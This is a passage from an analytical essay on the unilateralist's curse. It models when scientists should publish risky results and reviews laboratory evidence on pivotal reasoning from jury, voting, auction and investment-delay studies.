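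They also worry about who would be voting. Some people can't take the step because they decided long ago that it was a bad idea and never developed the means. A vote among those able to act would exclude these people and so lean towards action. The voters' errors would then tend to be in the same direction, and a majority would be less reliable than the table suggests.

### Larger groups

If every scientist makes the correction, a group of two or more has a 42% to 44% chance of publishing a harmful result. The chance of missing a beneficial result is 6% with two scientists, 14% with five and 17% with ten. A very large group publishes about 42% of harmful results and misses about 19% of beneficial ones, so it is wrong about 31% of the time.

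The correction stops large groups from becoming more dangerous, but it doesn't let them use their extra evidence. Each added scientist makes the others slightly more reluctant to publish, and the group becomes slightly worse at judging results. Better judgment helps, but a large group still does worse than a single scientist. If each scientist is right 90% of the time, a very large group that corrects publishes 24% of harmful results and misses 8% of beneficial ones, for an average error of 16%, compared with 10% for one scientist deciding alone.

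### Why evidence that comes in degrees makes such a difference

The correction works much better in the bell-curve model. When four actors face a step worth −1, they take it about 50% of the time under the naive rule, but only 9% of the time if they all use the best shared threshold, which is 1. If the step is worth +1 instead, using that threshold raises their chance of missing it from under 0.1% to 6%.

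Bostrom and colleagues compare several rules for a group of five in this model. Under the "tallest decides" rule, the tallest person goes ahead if their estimate is positive and everyone else stays out. Under pooled information, the actors share their estimates and go ahead if the average is positive. The last column below is the average payoff over all the steps the group might face.

| Rule | Takes a step worth −1 | Misses a step worth +1 | Average payoff |
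|---|---|---|---|
| Naive rule | 58% | 0.01% | 0.21 |
| Tallest decides | 16% | 16% | 0.28 |
| Shared threshold of 1.13 | 8% | 5% | 0.33 |
| Majority vote | 3% | 3% | 0.35 |
| Pooled information | 1% | 1% | 0.36 |
| Knowing the true value | 0% | 0% | 0.40 |

Bostrom and colleagues add that both the tallest actor and the threshold come close to the rules that require communication. This seems a little generous to the tallest actor, who takes a step worth −1 twice as often as the threshold group does and misses a step worth +1 three times as often. But the threshold achieves over 80% of the payoff possible with perfect knowledge, without any communication. It also removes almost all of the group's bias towards action. Half of all steps are worth taking, and the naive group takes 83% of all steps while the threshold group takes 51%.

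When steps vary in value, part of the improvement comes from the threshold group making its mistakes mainly on steps that hardly matter. It still takes a step worth −0.5 about 23% of the time, but it takes one worth −2 only 0.4% of the time, compared with about 11% for the naive group.

A game with fixed stakes shows that this isn't the whole explanation. Lewis and colleagues used the game in one of their experiments, and Baldava's *Unilateralist*, a computer simulation of it, sets out the rules. A prize is in box A or box B with equal probability. The group opens box A unless at least one member chooses box B, in which case everybody gets box B. Each member receives a private clue that points to one of the boxes, with a strength between 51 and 100 that gives the percentage chance that the clue is right.

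Suppose the clues' strengths are spread evenly between 50% and 100%. The average clue is then right 75% of the time, like the scientists' impressions, so a naive group of five has the same error rates as the scientists had before correcting. It opens box B 76% of the time when the prize isn't there and misses the prize 0.1% of the time when it is. With the correction, in the symmetric equilibrium, a member chooses box B only if her clue points there with a strength of at least 82%. The group then wrongly opens box B 16% of the time and misses the prize there 13% of the time, for an average error of about 14%, compared with 29% for the scientists after correcting.

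The scientists can only choose at random which good impressions to hold back on, whereas the players can hold back on weak clues and act on strong ones. This lets the players beat a single decider, who would be wrong 25% of the time, and get fairly close to a majority vote, which would be wrong 10% of the time. They also do better in larger groups. With fifty players, each should wait for a clue of about 97%, and the group would open box B wrongly 6% of the time and miss the prize there 3% of the time.

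Results in the bell-curve model also improve with group size, for a similar reason. When everyone uses the same threshold, the group acts if its highest estimate is above it. The right threshold allows for how much the highest estimate overshoots on average, so the remaining error comes from variation in the overshoot, which shrinks as the group grows. The standard deviation is 1 for a single actor's error, 0.67 for the overshoot of the highest of five estimates, and 0.53 for the highest of twenty. Twenty actors who share the right threshold get an average payoff of 0.35, compared with 0.09 under the naive rule.

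These results depend on very strong evidence being trustworthy. In the bell-curve model, huge errors are so rare that an extreme estimate is a good sign that the step is valuable. If large errors were more common, following a Laplace distribution with the same typical size of 1, the overshoot of the highest estimate in a large group would vary by about 0.91, and most of the advantage over a single decider would disappear. In the box game, a 97% clue is right 97% of the time, and the players know it. But a scientist who feels 97% sure that publishing is safe may be badly wrong about how strong her evidence is, and that mistake may be why she is the one who publishes.

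### Are rational actors still cursed?

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* is right that the original theorem doesn't apply to people who reason about being pivotal. In the scientists' model, actors who make this correction never take more than 44% of harmful steps, and in the box game a large group makes very few mistakes of either kind.

Still, "not so cursed" is a poor description of five rational scientists who publish 43% of dangerous results and judge worse as a group than any one of them would alone. The post's summary is more careful than its title. It says that rational, altruistic actors "may or may not" come to avoid the mistake as their number grows, and that they can do "far better" with something like a majority vote. The figures support both statements. The correction lowers the scientists' average error by about 9 points compared with the naive rule, and a majority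 vote lowers it by another 18.

How much of the curse remains depends mostly on the quality of people's evidence. If each person has little more than a good or bad impression, the correction prevents under half of the harmful publications. If some people have strong evidence and can recognise that it is strong, the correction prevents most of them. An early judgment about a new technology is probably closer to the first case, since people have had little time to gather strong evidence.

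### When a later stage catches mistakes

Caution does more harm than good if somebody else is likely to stop a harmful step in time. Armstrong makes this point about drug development and similar fields. In the model, suppose a later review stops 90% of harmful results before they do any damage and lets all the beneficial ones through. Each scientist then wants a result published if it has more than about a 9% chance of being beneficial, and the best shared rule is to publish on 89% of good impressions rather than 43%. If the review stops more than about 96% of harmful results, the scientists should follow the naive rule and publish on every good impression.

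A scientist who relies on this has to be confident that the review works. Armstrong gives leaded gasoline as a warning. Governments in the 1920s were not equipped to detect and regulate pollution, so there was no check on the product's designer, and Armstrong argues that the designer should have taken much more care. He also says that people have little data about rare disasters and must rely on models, so different actors reach very different conclusions. In the bell-curve model, doubling the size of everyone's errors doubles how far the most optimistic actor typically overshoots. The correction can therefore need to be largest where the usual checks are least suited to the danger.

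### What if nobody else corrects?

So far we have assumed that everyone makes the correction. Someone who makes it alone should be more cautious than the shared rule requires, but achieves much less.

If one of two actors in the bell-curve model follows the naive rule, the other's best threshold is about 0.84, compared with 0.54 if both correct. It is higher because a naive partner stays out only if his estimate is below zero, which is worse news about the step than an estimate below 0.54. The average payoff is 0.28 if neither corrects, 0.30 if one does, and 0.31 if both do, so one actor correcting alone achieves about two thirds of the gain from both correcting.

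With four naive colleagues, her best threshold is about 3.3. Only about one estimate in a hundred is that high, so she should almost never act. But if the step is worth −1, the group's chance of taking it falls only from 58% to 50% even if she never acts. In a group of ten, it would fall from 82% to 79%. Correcting alone achieves less than a fifth of the gain that five people would get by correcting together.

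Even so, she should not simply follow her own estimate, because her choice still matters only when all four colleagues hold back. For a step worth −1, all four hold back 50% of the time, and her own estimate is positive 16% of the time. Multiplying the two gives 8 points, which is all the harm she can prevent.

Her restraint also sacrifices almost no benefit. If the step is worth +1 and she never acts, the chance that the group misses it rises from 0.01% to 0.06%, because any one of her four eager colleagues can take it. When everyone corrects, the group has to give up some benefits to avoid the harms, but a lone corrector can rely on her colleagues to take beneficial steps.

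She can do more good by persuading the others. If the step is worth −1, here is how the chance that the group takes it falls as more of the five adopt the shared threshold of 1.13:

| Number using the threshold | Chance that the group takes the step |
|---|---|
| 0 | 58% |
| 1 | 51% |
| 2 | 42% |
| 3 | 33% |
| 4 | 21% |
| 5 | 8% |

Each additional person who corrects for overoptimism lowers the chance of harm by more than the previous one did. If one of the five refuses to correct, the chance rises from 8% to 21%, and it is still 16% if the other four respond by never acting. That is the same as choosing one person arbitrarily, such as the tallest, to decide, except that the decision falls to whoever refuses to correct. The claim that rational actors aren't so cursed therefore depends on how many of the others are also rational.

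Bostrom and colleagues suggest another rule that a scientist could follow alone. She imagines a majority vote among everybody able to take the step, and goes ahead only if she thinks the vote would approve it. This doesn't help if she knows nothing about her colleagues' opinions. If she has a good impression, there is about a 78% chance that at least two of the other four have one too, which would make a majority. She would therefore publish, as would anyone else with a good impression, just as under the naive rule. Bostrom and colleagues expect the imagined vote to help if the most optimistic people realize that they are unusually optimistic. The pivotal correction leads her to that realization by having her consider the cases in which nobody else would publish.

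How far a lone corrector should go therefore depends on whether her colleagues are naive. If all five scientists assumed the others were naive and never published, they would be wrong 50% of the time, compared with 38% under the naive rule. Lewis and colleagues found that people usually act too often, which supports the stricter threshold. But they also found that people sometimes decline a step that looks worthwhile because they don't want sole responsibility if it turns out badly. This reduced the excess action when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high. Someone who assumed her colleagues were naive in that situation would be too cautious.

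## Do people reason this way when they are tested?

How cautious a scientist should be depends on whether her colleagues also correct for their own optimism, so it matters how real people behave. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that most people can make this correction. Their shared threshold is right only for actors who know how much true values and errors vary, that the errors are independent, and that everybody else is using the same threshold. Bostrom and colleagues use this doubt to argue for simpler norms, such as accepting the result of a vote.

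The forum post on rational unilateralists bases its more hopeful view on a laboratory study of juries and a study of companies bidding in federal auctions. But people can act as if they had made the correction without reasoning their way to it, and a habit that gives the right answer in a jury may give the wrong one when a scientist is deciding whether to publish a paper.

### Laboratory juries

*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) tested groups of three or six participants on a decision like a jury's. Each participant had private information about the right answer. Some groups needed a unanimous vote to choose the option that stood for conviction, while others needed only a majority, and some groups deliberated before they voted.

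Under the unanimity rule, a large fraction of participants voted to convict even when their own information pointed to innocence. Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model predicts roughly this, but a juror who followed only her own evidence would never do it. The equivalent in the scientists' case is staying silent despite having a good impression.

The group verdicts fitted the model less well. Feddersen and Pesendorfer predicted that unanimous juries would convict more innocent people than majority juries, but in the laboratory the unanimous juries convicted fewer. For the groups that did not deliberate, Guarnaschelli and colleagues account for both findings with a quantal response equilibrium, a model in which people make mistakes, make them less often when they would lose more by them, and allow for others' mistakes.

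Fairly small lapses can reverse the prediction that unanimity convicts more innocent defendants. Suppose six jurors have signals that are right 75% of the time and want to convict if guilt is more likely than innocence. In equilibrium under unanimity, a juror with an innocent signal votes to convict 64% of the time, and the jury convicts 15% of innocent defendants. If four votes are enough, the jury convicts 4%. Now suppose jurors mistakenly vote against their signals 10% of the time under the four-vote rule. Under unanimity, suppose they mistakenly vote to acquit on 10% of guilty signals and vote to convict on 45% of innocent signals instead of 64%. The four-vote jury then convicts 7% of innocent defendants and the unanimous jury 3%.

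This is bad news for the scientists, even though it seems to favor unanimity. Acquitting a guilty defendant corresponds to publishing a harmful result, and the unanimous jury with lapses acquits 76% of guilty defendants. If the jurors followed their signals apart from the 10% of mistakes, it would acquit 88%. Their partial correction therefore lowers the more dangerous error by only 12 points, while perfect reasoners would lower it from 82% to 43%. When one person can act alone, a lapse by one scientist can undo the restraint of the other five.

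Later experiments support the finding about individual votes. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* used a larger jury and a higher bar for conviction than earlier work, and found that people vote strategically but generally less than the theory predicts. In most of these experiments, participants know exactly how accurate their signals are, but few scientists do. Li and Suzuki (2015), in *Jury Voting without Objective Probability*, removed this information and compared voting under majority and unanimity rules. Their participants still voted strategically. This suggests that people can allow for a voting rule without numbers to calculate with, which weakens one part of the feasibility objection.

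People do not always manage to condition on being pivotal, though. Ward's doctoral dissertation, *Essays in Experimental Economics*, tested several variations on the jury game. In most of them, a large share of participants behaved as though they had conditioned on being pivotal, but in one they largely failed to. Ward suggests that people may struggle to work out what others know when the others' strategies are counterintuitive. Publishing on 43% of one's good impressions is a counterintuitive strategy, so a scientist may find it hard to say what to infer from her colleagues' silence, even if she understands in general that it is informative.

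### Voters who know that they don't know

*The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory* (Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey, 2005) reports the first laboratory test of the theory that uninformed voters should abstain or vote to cancel out partisans. The 56 participants were Princeton students, who voted in groups of seven over 30 rounds, with new groups each round.

In each round, a die determined whether the group had jar 1, with six white balls and two red ones, or jar 2, with six white balls and two yellow ones. Each student privately drew one ball. A red or yellow ball revealed the jar and a white ball revealed nothing, so a student had a 25% chance of being informed. Everyone then voted for jar 1, voted for jar 2 or abstained. Each member earned 80 cents if the majority chose the right jar and 5 cents if it didn't, whether or not they had voted. In some rounds, a computer also cast two or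 four votes for jar 1, to play the part of the partisans.

An uninformed student has reason to abstain even when jar 1 is slightly more likely. Suppose jar 1 has a 5 in 9 chance (about 56%) of being the right jar, there are no computer votes, and the other uninformed students abstain. There is an 18% chance that none of the other six students is informed. In that case, a vote for jar 1 replaces a coin toss with a slightly better guess, which raises the group's overall chance of being right by 1 percentage point. There is a 36% chance that exactly one of the others is informed. In that case, if jar 2 is right, a vote for jar 1 turns a correct decision into a tie, which lowers the group's overall chance by 8 points. The student should therefore abstain, although voting for jar 1 costs only about 5 cents on average.

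The students came close to the predictions. The table shows what those with a white ball did:

| Chance of jar 1 | Computer votes for jar 1 | Predicted votes for jar 2 | Actual votes for jar 2 | Actual votes for jar 1 | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0% | 8% | 0.5% | 91% |
| 50% | 2 | 36% | 43% | 6% | 51% |
| 50% | 4 | 76% | 77% | 4% | 19% |
| 56% | 0 | 0% | 7% | 20% | 73% |
| 56% | 2 | 33% | 30% | 6% | 63% |
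| 56% | 4 | 73% | 58% | 4% | 38% |

All 422 of the informed votes were for the right jar, so the students understood the task. Battaglini and colleagues compare these results with a simpler theory, in which people vote when they feel sure enough of their opinion. Under that theory, students who drew a white ball would never vote for jar 2, since jar 1 is at least as likely. But when jar 1 was 56% likely and the computer cast four votes for it, 58% of them voted for jar 2.

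The simpler theory does better in one case, when there are no computer votes and jar 1 is slightly more likely. There, a fifth of the uninformed students voted for jar 1. Most of these votes came from one session of 14 students, who voted for it 30% of the time, compared with 10% in the other session under identical conditions. With so few students, a few people's habits can move the averages a good deal. Students in the first session voted for jar 1 less often as the rounds went on, and students generally learned mostly in the early rounds of each condition.

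This is the strongest evidence that people can make the correction, but the setting makes it easy. Students with a white ball know that they have no evidence and that anyone with a colored ball has proof. They can get the right answer by following the ordinary rule that people who don't know should leave the decision to those who do. Morton and Tyran (2011) argue that letting better-informed voters decide is probably such a norm, rather than the result of calculating when a vote would be pivotal. The five scientists can't use this rule, because each has some evidence and nobody knows whose is better.

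### Does voting against your own evidence prove anything?

In the 2012 draft of *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction*, a study with computer opponents, Esponda and Vespa explain why the jury experiments can't settle how people reason. A juror's best vote depends on her beliefs about the other jurors, which the experimenters don't see, and any vote can be rational if those beliefs are mistaken enough. She may also want to avoid responsibility for the verdict. When conviction requires unanimity, one vote to acquit frees the defendant, so a juror who doesn't want to make that decision may vote to convict despite an innocent signal. Her vote would then match the theory's answer for a reason unrelated to the evidence. Lewis and colleagues noticed a similar reluctance to bear sole responsibility in their experiments on acting alone.

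Esponda and Vespa's design rules out both explanations. In each round, a computer draws one ball from a jar of ten red and blue balls. The participant knows how many balls of each color there are but doesn't see the one drawn. Two computer voters do see it. If the ball is red, both vote red. If it is blue, each votes blue with a probability the participant knows. The participant casts the third vote and earns $2 if the majority names the right color.

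Suppose that eight of the ten balls are red, and that each computer votes blue half the time when the ball is blue. In 1,000 rounds, the ball is red about 800 times. Both computers then vote red, so the participant's vote changes nothing. In the 200 or so rounds with a blue ball, the computers disagree about 100 times, and the participant's vote affects the result only in those rounds. Voting blue therefore wins about 950 rounds and voting red about 850, even though most of the balls are red.

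No other person is involved, so the participant doesn't have to guess anybody's strategy. She doesn't need Bayes' rule either, because the computers never disagree about a red ball. The only difficulty is seeing that she should consider just the rounds in which her vote counts. Blue is the right vote however many red balls are in the jar. In some rounds, Esponda and Vespa swapped the two colors so that a participant couldn't succeed by always voting blue.

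The study had 237 participants at New York University, and 118 of them played this version. About half of the 118 saw the ball's color, all the votes and their payoff after each round, and the rest saw nothing until the end. After 45 rounds, everybody wrote advice for another participant, answered two questions that hinted at the solution, and finally read a full explanation. The table gives the share who were voting correctly at each stage:

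| Stage | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| First round | about 10% | about 10% |
| After 40 rounds | 19% | 47% |
| After writing advice for somebody else | 22% | 50% |
| After the two hints | 28% | 52% |
| After the full explanation | 57% | 62% |

In the published version of *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction in the Laboratory*, Esponda and Vespa (2014) report that between 50% and 80% of participants behaved non-optimally, depending on feedback. The problem takes no arithmetic, yet participants did far worse than the jury experiments seemed to suggest they would.

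One of the hints asked participants to suppose that the ball was red and say whether their vote could then change the majority's choice. Of the 76 people who were still voting wrongly, 62 correctly answered that it couldn't, but only five of the 76 then began to vote correctly. So most of these people knew the fact the solution depends on and didn't use it when they voted.

The explanation helped more, and three quarters of participants voted correctly in the first round after reading it. But that round was identical to the example in the text, and many participants went wrong when the colors were swapped, which suggests that they had learned the answer to one case and not the reasoning behind it. Esponda and Vespa mention another possibility, that participants didn't read the explanation carefully because it came late in a long session and they earned nothing directly by doing so.

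Most people who went wrong did so systematically. Some voted sincerely, for whichever color was more common in the jar. Others conformed, voting for the color the computers were more likely to choose. Conformers considered how the others would vote, but they copied the votes they expected instead of asking what those votes would reveal. A scientist who favors publishing because she expects most of her colleagues to favor it is reasoning the same way.

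### When the other votes are visible

Esponda and Vespa then gave 58 new participants the same problem but let them see the two computer votes before casting their own. Whenever the computers disagreed, participants could work out from the votes that the ball must be blue. This time, 78% got it right, compared with 22% at the same stage when the votes were hidden and nobody received feedback.

The participants who could do this then faced the version with hidden votes, and 79% of them got it wrong. They understood what a disagreement between the computers meant and had acted on it many times, but they didn't think of it when they had to imagine the disagreement themselves. The difficulty is therefore mostly with hypothetical events. People can learn from what others do, but they have trouble learning from what others would have done in a case that may not arise.

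The visible version also rules out the simpler explanation that participants in the hidden version didn't bother to think because their votes rarely mattered. People who could see the votes also knew that theirs rarely mattered. In the first 45 rounds, the computers disagreed only about seven times for a typical participant, yet most people still learned to vote correctly when their votes mattered.

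Niederle and Vespa (2023), in *Cognitive Limitations*, review experiments on this difficulty, which they call the failure of contingent thinking. Contingent thinking means reasoning through the possible cases without knowing which one has occurred. A perfect Bayesian would reach the same conclusion whether she worked out what a piece of evidence meant before or after seeing it. Aina, Amelio and Brütt (2023), in *Contingent Belief Updating*, find that people's beliefs do depend on whether they have seen the evidence yet. They separate the effect of imagining evidence that hasn't arrived from the effect of comparing several possible pieces of evidence at once. The pivotal correction involves both, because the scientist has to imagine that none of her colleagues will publish and compare that case with the one in which somebody will.

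In the visible version of the scientists' case, the scientist would learn that the other four have examined the result and decided against publishing. Many people who would never have imagined this would probably understand its significance at once if they were told. If she can find out before she commits herself, that looks far more promising than training her to imagine it. But her colleagues' decisions are often private, and if she waits for them to reveal what they decided, they may be waiting for her to do the same.

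### Neglecting what other people's actions reveal

Eyster and Rabin (2005) built a formal model of this kind of mistake, called cursed equilibrium. Each player correctly predicts how often the others will take each action, but underestimates how much those actions depend on what the others know. A number χ (chi) measures this neglect, from 0 for a player who reasons perfectly to 1 for a "fully cursed" player, who treats other people's actions as unrelated to their evidence.

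For the five scientists, let *S*b be the chance that all four colleagues stay silent about a beneficial result, and *S*h the chance that they stay silent about a harmful one. A scientist with a good impression thinks that the result has a 75% chance of being beneficial, so the average chance of silence from her point of view is

S̄ = 0.75 × Sb + 0.25 × Sh

If she is cursed, she replaces the true chances with a mixture of the truth and this average:

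- if the result is beneficial: χS̄ + (1 − χ)Sb
- if the result is harmful: χS̄ + (1 − χ)Sh

When χ is 1, the two lines are the same. Her colleagues' silence then seems equally likely whether the result is good or bad, so supposing that she is pivotal doesn't change her 75% confidence, and she publishes. A fully cursed group therefore follows the naive rule, even if every member knows exactly how often the others publish.

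When χ is smaller, she is indifferent between publishing and staying silent if

Sh / Sb = 3 × (1 − χ/2) / (1 − 3χ/2)

With perfect reasoning this ratio is 3, as it was when the shared rule came out at 43%. A cursed scientist needs a larger ratio before silence puts her off, so the group settles on a bolder rule:

| Degree of neglect, χ | Share of good impressions published | Harmful results published | Beneficial results missed |
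|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43% | 43% | 14% |
| 0.25 | 52% | 50% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 62% | 2% |
| 0.65 or more | 100% | 76% | 0.1% |

Mild neglect does the group little harm overall. At χ = 0.25, its average error is still about 29%, because the group publishes more good results as well as more harmful ones, and the gains nearly offset the losses. But the group returns to the naive rule well before its members are fully cursed, so people who grasp a third of what their colleagues' silence means may do no better than people who grasp none of it.

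Eyster and Rabin applied their model to the errors in the jury experiments of Guarnaschelli and colleagues, but it fits other experiments less well. In the Princeton elections, a fully cursed student with a white ball would have voted for jar 1 whenever that jar was slightly more likely, but at most 20% of such students did. Perhaps people neglect others' information less when somebody else may have outright proof, because that possibility is easier to keep in mind than a colleague's slightly unfavorable impression.

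Esponda and Vespa also tested a version of their game in which cursedness can't explain mistakes. The computers don't see the ball, so their votes reveal nothing about it. The participant wins $2 if at least one of the three votes names the right color. The rules ensure that the computers never both vote blue, so there is always at least one vote for red and the participant should vote blue. A cursed player who knew how the computers voted would get this right, since there is no private information to neglect. Even so, 65% of the 61 participants failed. They seem to have had trouble thinking through the cases, regardless of what the other players know.

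This matters for teaching the correction. Telling a scientist that her colleagues' silence is evidence would fix cursedness, but it wouldn't be enough for someone who doesn't separate the cases where her choice affects the outcome from those where it doesn't.

### Bidders

Auction experiments have long been less encouraging than voting experiments. In laboratory auctions for items with a common value, people regularly bid too much and lose money. Esponda and Vespa find the contrast puzzling because the reasoning is the same in both settings. Their results suggest the difference arises because a juror can reach the right vote for the wrong reason, while a bidder who neglects what winning reveals has no obvious other reason to bid less.

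Charness and Levin (2009) simplified the problem by removing the other bidders. Esponda and Vespa describe one version of this experiment, which uses 50 cards worth 20 and 50 cards worth 119. The participant makes an offer for a card without knowing its value. If the offer is at least the card's value, she receives one and a half times that value and pays what she offered. Otherwise she receives and pays nothing.

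An offer of 20 buys only the cheap cards, for a profit of 10 half the time, or 5 on average. An offer of 119 buys any card, and makes 59.5 on a valuable card but loses 89 on a cheap one, for an average loss of 14.75. About half of the participants still offered 119. Neglecting what a sale reveals can't alone explain this, because someone who forgot that an offer of 20 buys only cheap cards would find that offer even more attractive. Charness and Levin ran a separate experiment with lotteries to address the possibility that people just like the gamble.

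Knowing exactly how the other side behaves doesn't seem to stop people from overbidding either. In Ivanov, Levin and Niederle (2010), people bid against their own earlier strategies in a two-person auction and still bid too high. This evidence is weaker, since people also overbid in auctions of that format when they know exactly what the item is worth to them.

The forum post's other example is more favorable. Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter (2003) studied federal auctions of oil leases and found that the companies bid much as the theory predicts. So at least some organizations allow for the winner's curse, with large sums at stake and without being told how their rivals will bid.

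This probably doesn't support the post's claim about people in general. Oil companies bid repeatedly, employ specialists, and eventually find out by drilling what a lease was worth. A company that keeps overpaying will lose money until it changes its method or stops bidding. The students in the laboratory had an hour or two to learn. Those who received feedback after every round did much better than those who didn't, but their improvement leveled off with about half still voting wrongly.

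A scientist deciding whether to publish a dangerous result gets almost none of this help. She may face such a decision once in her career. If she publishes, any harm may come years later and be hard to trace to her paper, and if she stays silent, she may never learn whether the result would have helped.

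## What must you know about the others, and what if you do not know it?

A scientist who reasons perfectly about being pivotal can still get the wrong answer, because the reasoning needs figures that she can't look up. Her confidence fell from 75% to 4% on the assumption that exactly four colleagues had the result and had examined it, that each had an independent impression that was right 75% of the time, and that each would publish if that impression was good. In a footnote to their working paper, Bostrom and colleagues concede that real actors are likely to differ in their priors, share some of their information and be unsure how many others there are. They add that a model can allow for all this, but only by becoming far more complex.

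### Did the others look?

Suppose each colleague has only a 20% chance of having considered publishing. Their silence is then the same evidence as that of colleagues who always consider it but publish on only a fifth of their good impressions. The scientist's chance of being right when she is pivotal is therefore 66% rather than 4%, so she should publish.

The same break-even point of 43% applies. If each colleague is less likely than that to have considered the matter, all five should follow the naive rule. If the chance is 60%, each should publish on about 71% of her good impressions, because colleagues who haven't considered the matter won't publish, which already lowers the risk of publishing by mistake.

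These figures apply when each colleague looks at the result, or doesn't, independently of the others. If the result sits in an appendix that either everybody reads or nobody does, much less doubt about whether the others looked is enough to justify publishing, as in the earlier case of a 15% chance that nobody else had looked. The scientist is certain to be pivotal if nobody else looked and seldom pivotal if everybody did, so supposing that she is pivotal makes it much more likely that nobody else looked.

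The same effect arises when she doesn't know how many others there are. *Information aggregation in Poisson elections* (Ekmekci and Lauermann, 2022) studies large elections in which the number of voters is uncertain, and its results depend on a voter being more likely to be pivotal when the electorate is small. Suppose the scientist thinks she is equally likely to have four naive colleagues or none. She can't just put the average, two, into the formula, which would give a 25% chance of benefit in the pivotal case. The correct figure is 70%, because she is much more likely to be pivotal if she has no colleagues.

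Ekmekci and Lauermann also find that elections with common interests reliably reach the right decision only if the expected number of voters doesn't depend on which option is better. That condition could easily fail for a risky technology, since people who think a line of research is dangerous may never enter it. Suppose four other scientists could publish a beneficial result, but only two could publish a harmful one. If the scientist knew that nobody else would publish, she should put the chance of benefit at 2%, because having so few people pursue a result is itself evidence that it is harmful.

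### What does it mean that nobody has done it yet?

If a step has been available for a while and no one has taken it, that is evidence against the step only to the extent that others noticed the opportunity, were able to take it, and would have taken it if their own evidence had been favorable. If the chances of these for each colleague are 50%, 80% and 60%, each given the ones before, their product, 24%, is the chance that a colleague with favorable evidence would have published. Seeing that four such colleagues have not published then lowers the scientist's confidence from 75% to 63%.

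How much the others' silence tells you also depends on how long it has lasted. Suppose all four colleagues have examined the result, and any who favor publishing will do so at a random moment within a year. The chance of benefit is 44% after six months of silence and 4% after a year. Someone who treats early silence as a final decision not to publish will give it too much weight.

An ideal reasoner who has made the pivotal correction gains nothing more by waiting to see whether a colleague publishes. If one does, the scientist has no decision left to make, and if nobody does, she is in exactly the situation she supposed on the first day when she made the correction. Waiting can still help a real person because, as Esponda and Vespa found, people understand a visible choice much better than an imagined one. New evidence might also arrive in the meantime, or a colleague might let slip what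 he thinks.

Another problem with waiting is that if everybody does it, nobody learns anything from the others. Chamley and Gale's *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment* (1994) analyzes firms that may each have a private opportunity to invest. Having an opportunity is a sign that conditions are good, and a firm reveals that it has one only by investing. Ohio State University's lecture notes on the paper include an example with two firms. Conditions are equally likely to be good or bad. Each firm has a 75% chance of an opportunity in good conditions and a 25% chance in bad ones. Investing costs 0.6 and returns 1 if conditions are good and nothing otherwise.

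A firm with an opportunity can invest at once for an expected profit of 0.75 − 0.6 = 0.15. If it knew that the other firm also had an opportunity, it would be 90% sure of good conditions and expect a profit of 0.30. If it knew that the other had none, it would expect to lose 0.10 and would stay out. The chance that the other firm has an opportunity is 62.5%, so if the firm learned this before deciding, its expected profit would be 0.625 × 0.30 ≈ 0.19. Waiting one period to find out is therefore better than investing at once, unless the delay reduces the profit by more than a fifth.

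But if both firms wait, neither learns anything. If waiting a period costs a tenth of the profit, in equilibrium each firm invests at once with probability 8/9 and otherwise waits. Its expected profit is 0.15, the same as if it couldn't see the other firm. According to the Ohio State notes, it is a general result that strategic delay uses up all the gains from learning. If both firms happen to wait, each takes the other's inaction as bad news and neither ever invests, even though both had good news.

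Chamley and Gale find that with many firms, a period of low investment is followed by a surge or a collapse, and that adding more firms only increases the number that delay. When there are very many firms and they lose almost nothing by waiting, investment can no longer be too high, but it can still be too low.

A firm that sees others invest can follow them, but once one scientist publishes, the others have nothing left to follow. Patient scientists can therefore learn only from each other's silence, which is weak evidence about the result when they are all waiting for someone else to move. A scientist who knows that her colleagues are cautious and waiting in this way should treat their inaction much as she would if they hadn't looked.

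### When the others rely on the same evidence

The silence of four colleagues counts as four pieces of evidence only if their errors are independent. If all four formed their impressions from the same dataset, which the scientist hasn't used, they are right or wrong together, and their silence counts as one bad signal. That signal cancels her good one and leaves the chance of benefit at 50%.

| What the four silent colleagues relied on | Chance of benefit when she is pivotal |
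|---|---|
| Four separate sources | 4% |
| Two separate sources, two colleagues to each | 25% |
| One source, different from hers | 50% |
| The same source as hers | 75% |

The last row may look odd, since colleagues who had her evidence and followed the naive rule would have published. If they are silent, there must be another reason, such as not having looked, and their silence then adds nothing to what she knew. Shared errors also weaken the curse. Five naive scientists who rely on the same source publish 25% of harmful results, as one scientist would, instead of the 76% they would publish if their errors were independent.

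Most groups fall between full independence and a single shared impression. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, consider jurors who separately interpret one body of evidence, which may be misleading. As the jury grows, the chance that a majority reads the evidence correctly approaches 1, but the chance of a correct verdict rises only to the chance that the evidence isn't misleading.

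In the scientists' case, suppose the published data point the right way 90% of the time and each scientist reads them correctly 75% of the time. A good impression makes our scientist 70% confident of benefit. If she supposes that her four naive colleagues are silent, her confidence falls to 13%. Even a hundred silent colleagues could not lower it below 10%, because they might all have read misleading data correctly. So an actor who would go ahead on a 5% chance of an enormous benefit has no reason to stop here, however many others hold back. Dietrich and List reach the corresponding conclusion for trials, that no jury of any size can establish guilt if the standard of reasonable doubt is strict enough.

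Dependence can also arise because some cases are easier than others. *Strategic Voting with Almost Perfect Signals* (Venturini, 2015) models trials in which the evidence is sometimes so strong, like a DNA match, that every juror gets the right signal. Suppose 80% of results are that clear and each scientist is right 75% of the time about the rest, so each is right 95% of the time overall. If a scientist put 95% into the formula for five actors, she would conclude that her chance of being right when pivotal was about 1 in 7,000. The correct figure is still 4%, because the five disagree only on hard cases, where each is right 75% of the time. Using 95% in the formula makes her too cautious here, but she would be overconfident if she trusted her own 95% and ignored her colleagues.

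### When the others are better judges or want different things

When a colleague who follows the naive rule stays silent, the odds of benefit fall by a factor that depends on his accuracy. The factor is 1.5 if he is right 60% of the time and 9 if he is right 90% of the time. Our scientist's good impression multiplies the odds by 3. One silent colleague at 90% therefore leaves her with a 25% chance of benefit, while four silent colleagues at 60% leave her with 37%, so her colleagues' accuracy can matter more than their number.

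Treating everyone as average can mislead her too. If one colleague is right 95% of the time and another 55%, treating both as 75% accurate would leave her at 25%, when the correct figure is 11%. *Voting as communicating mandates multiple candidates and the signaling voters curse* makes a related point about elections. Candidates can't see how well informed each voter is, so they respond to every vote as if its quality were average. This is right on average but gives too much weight to people who know little.

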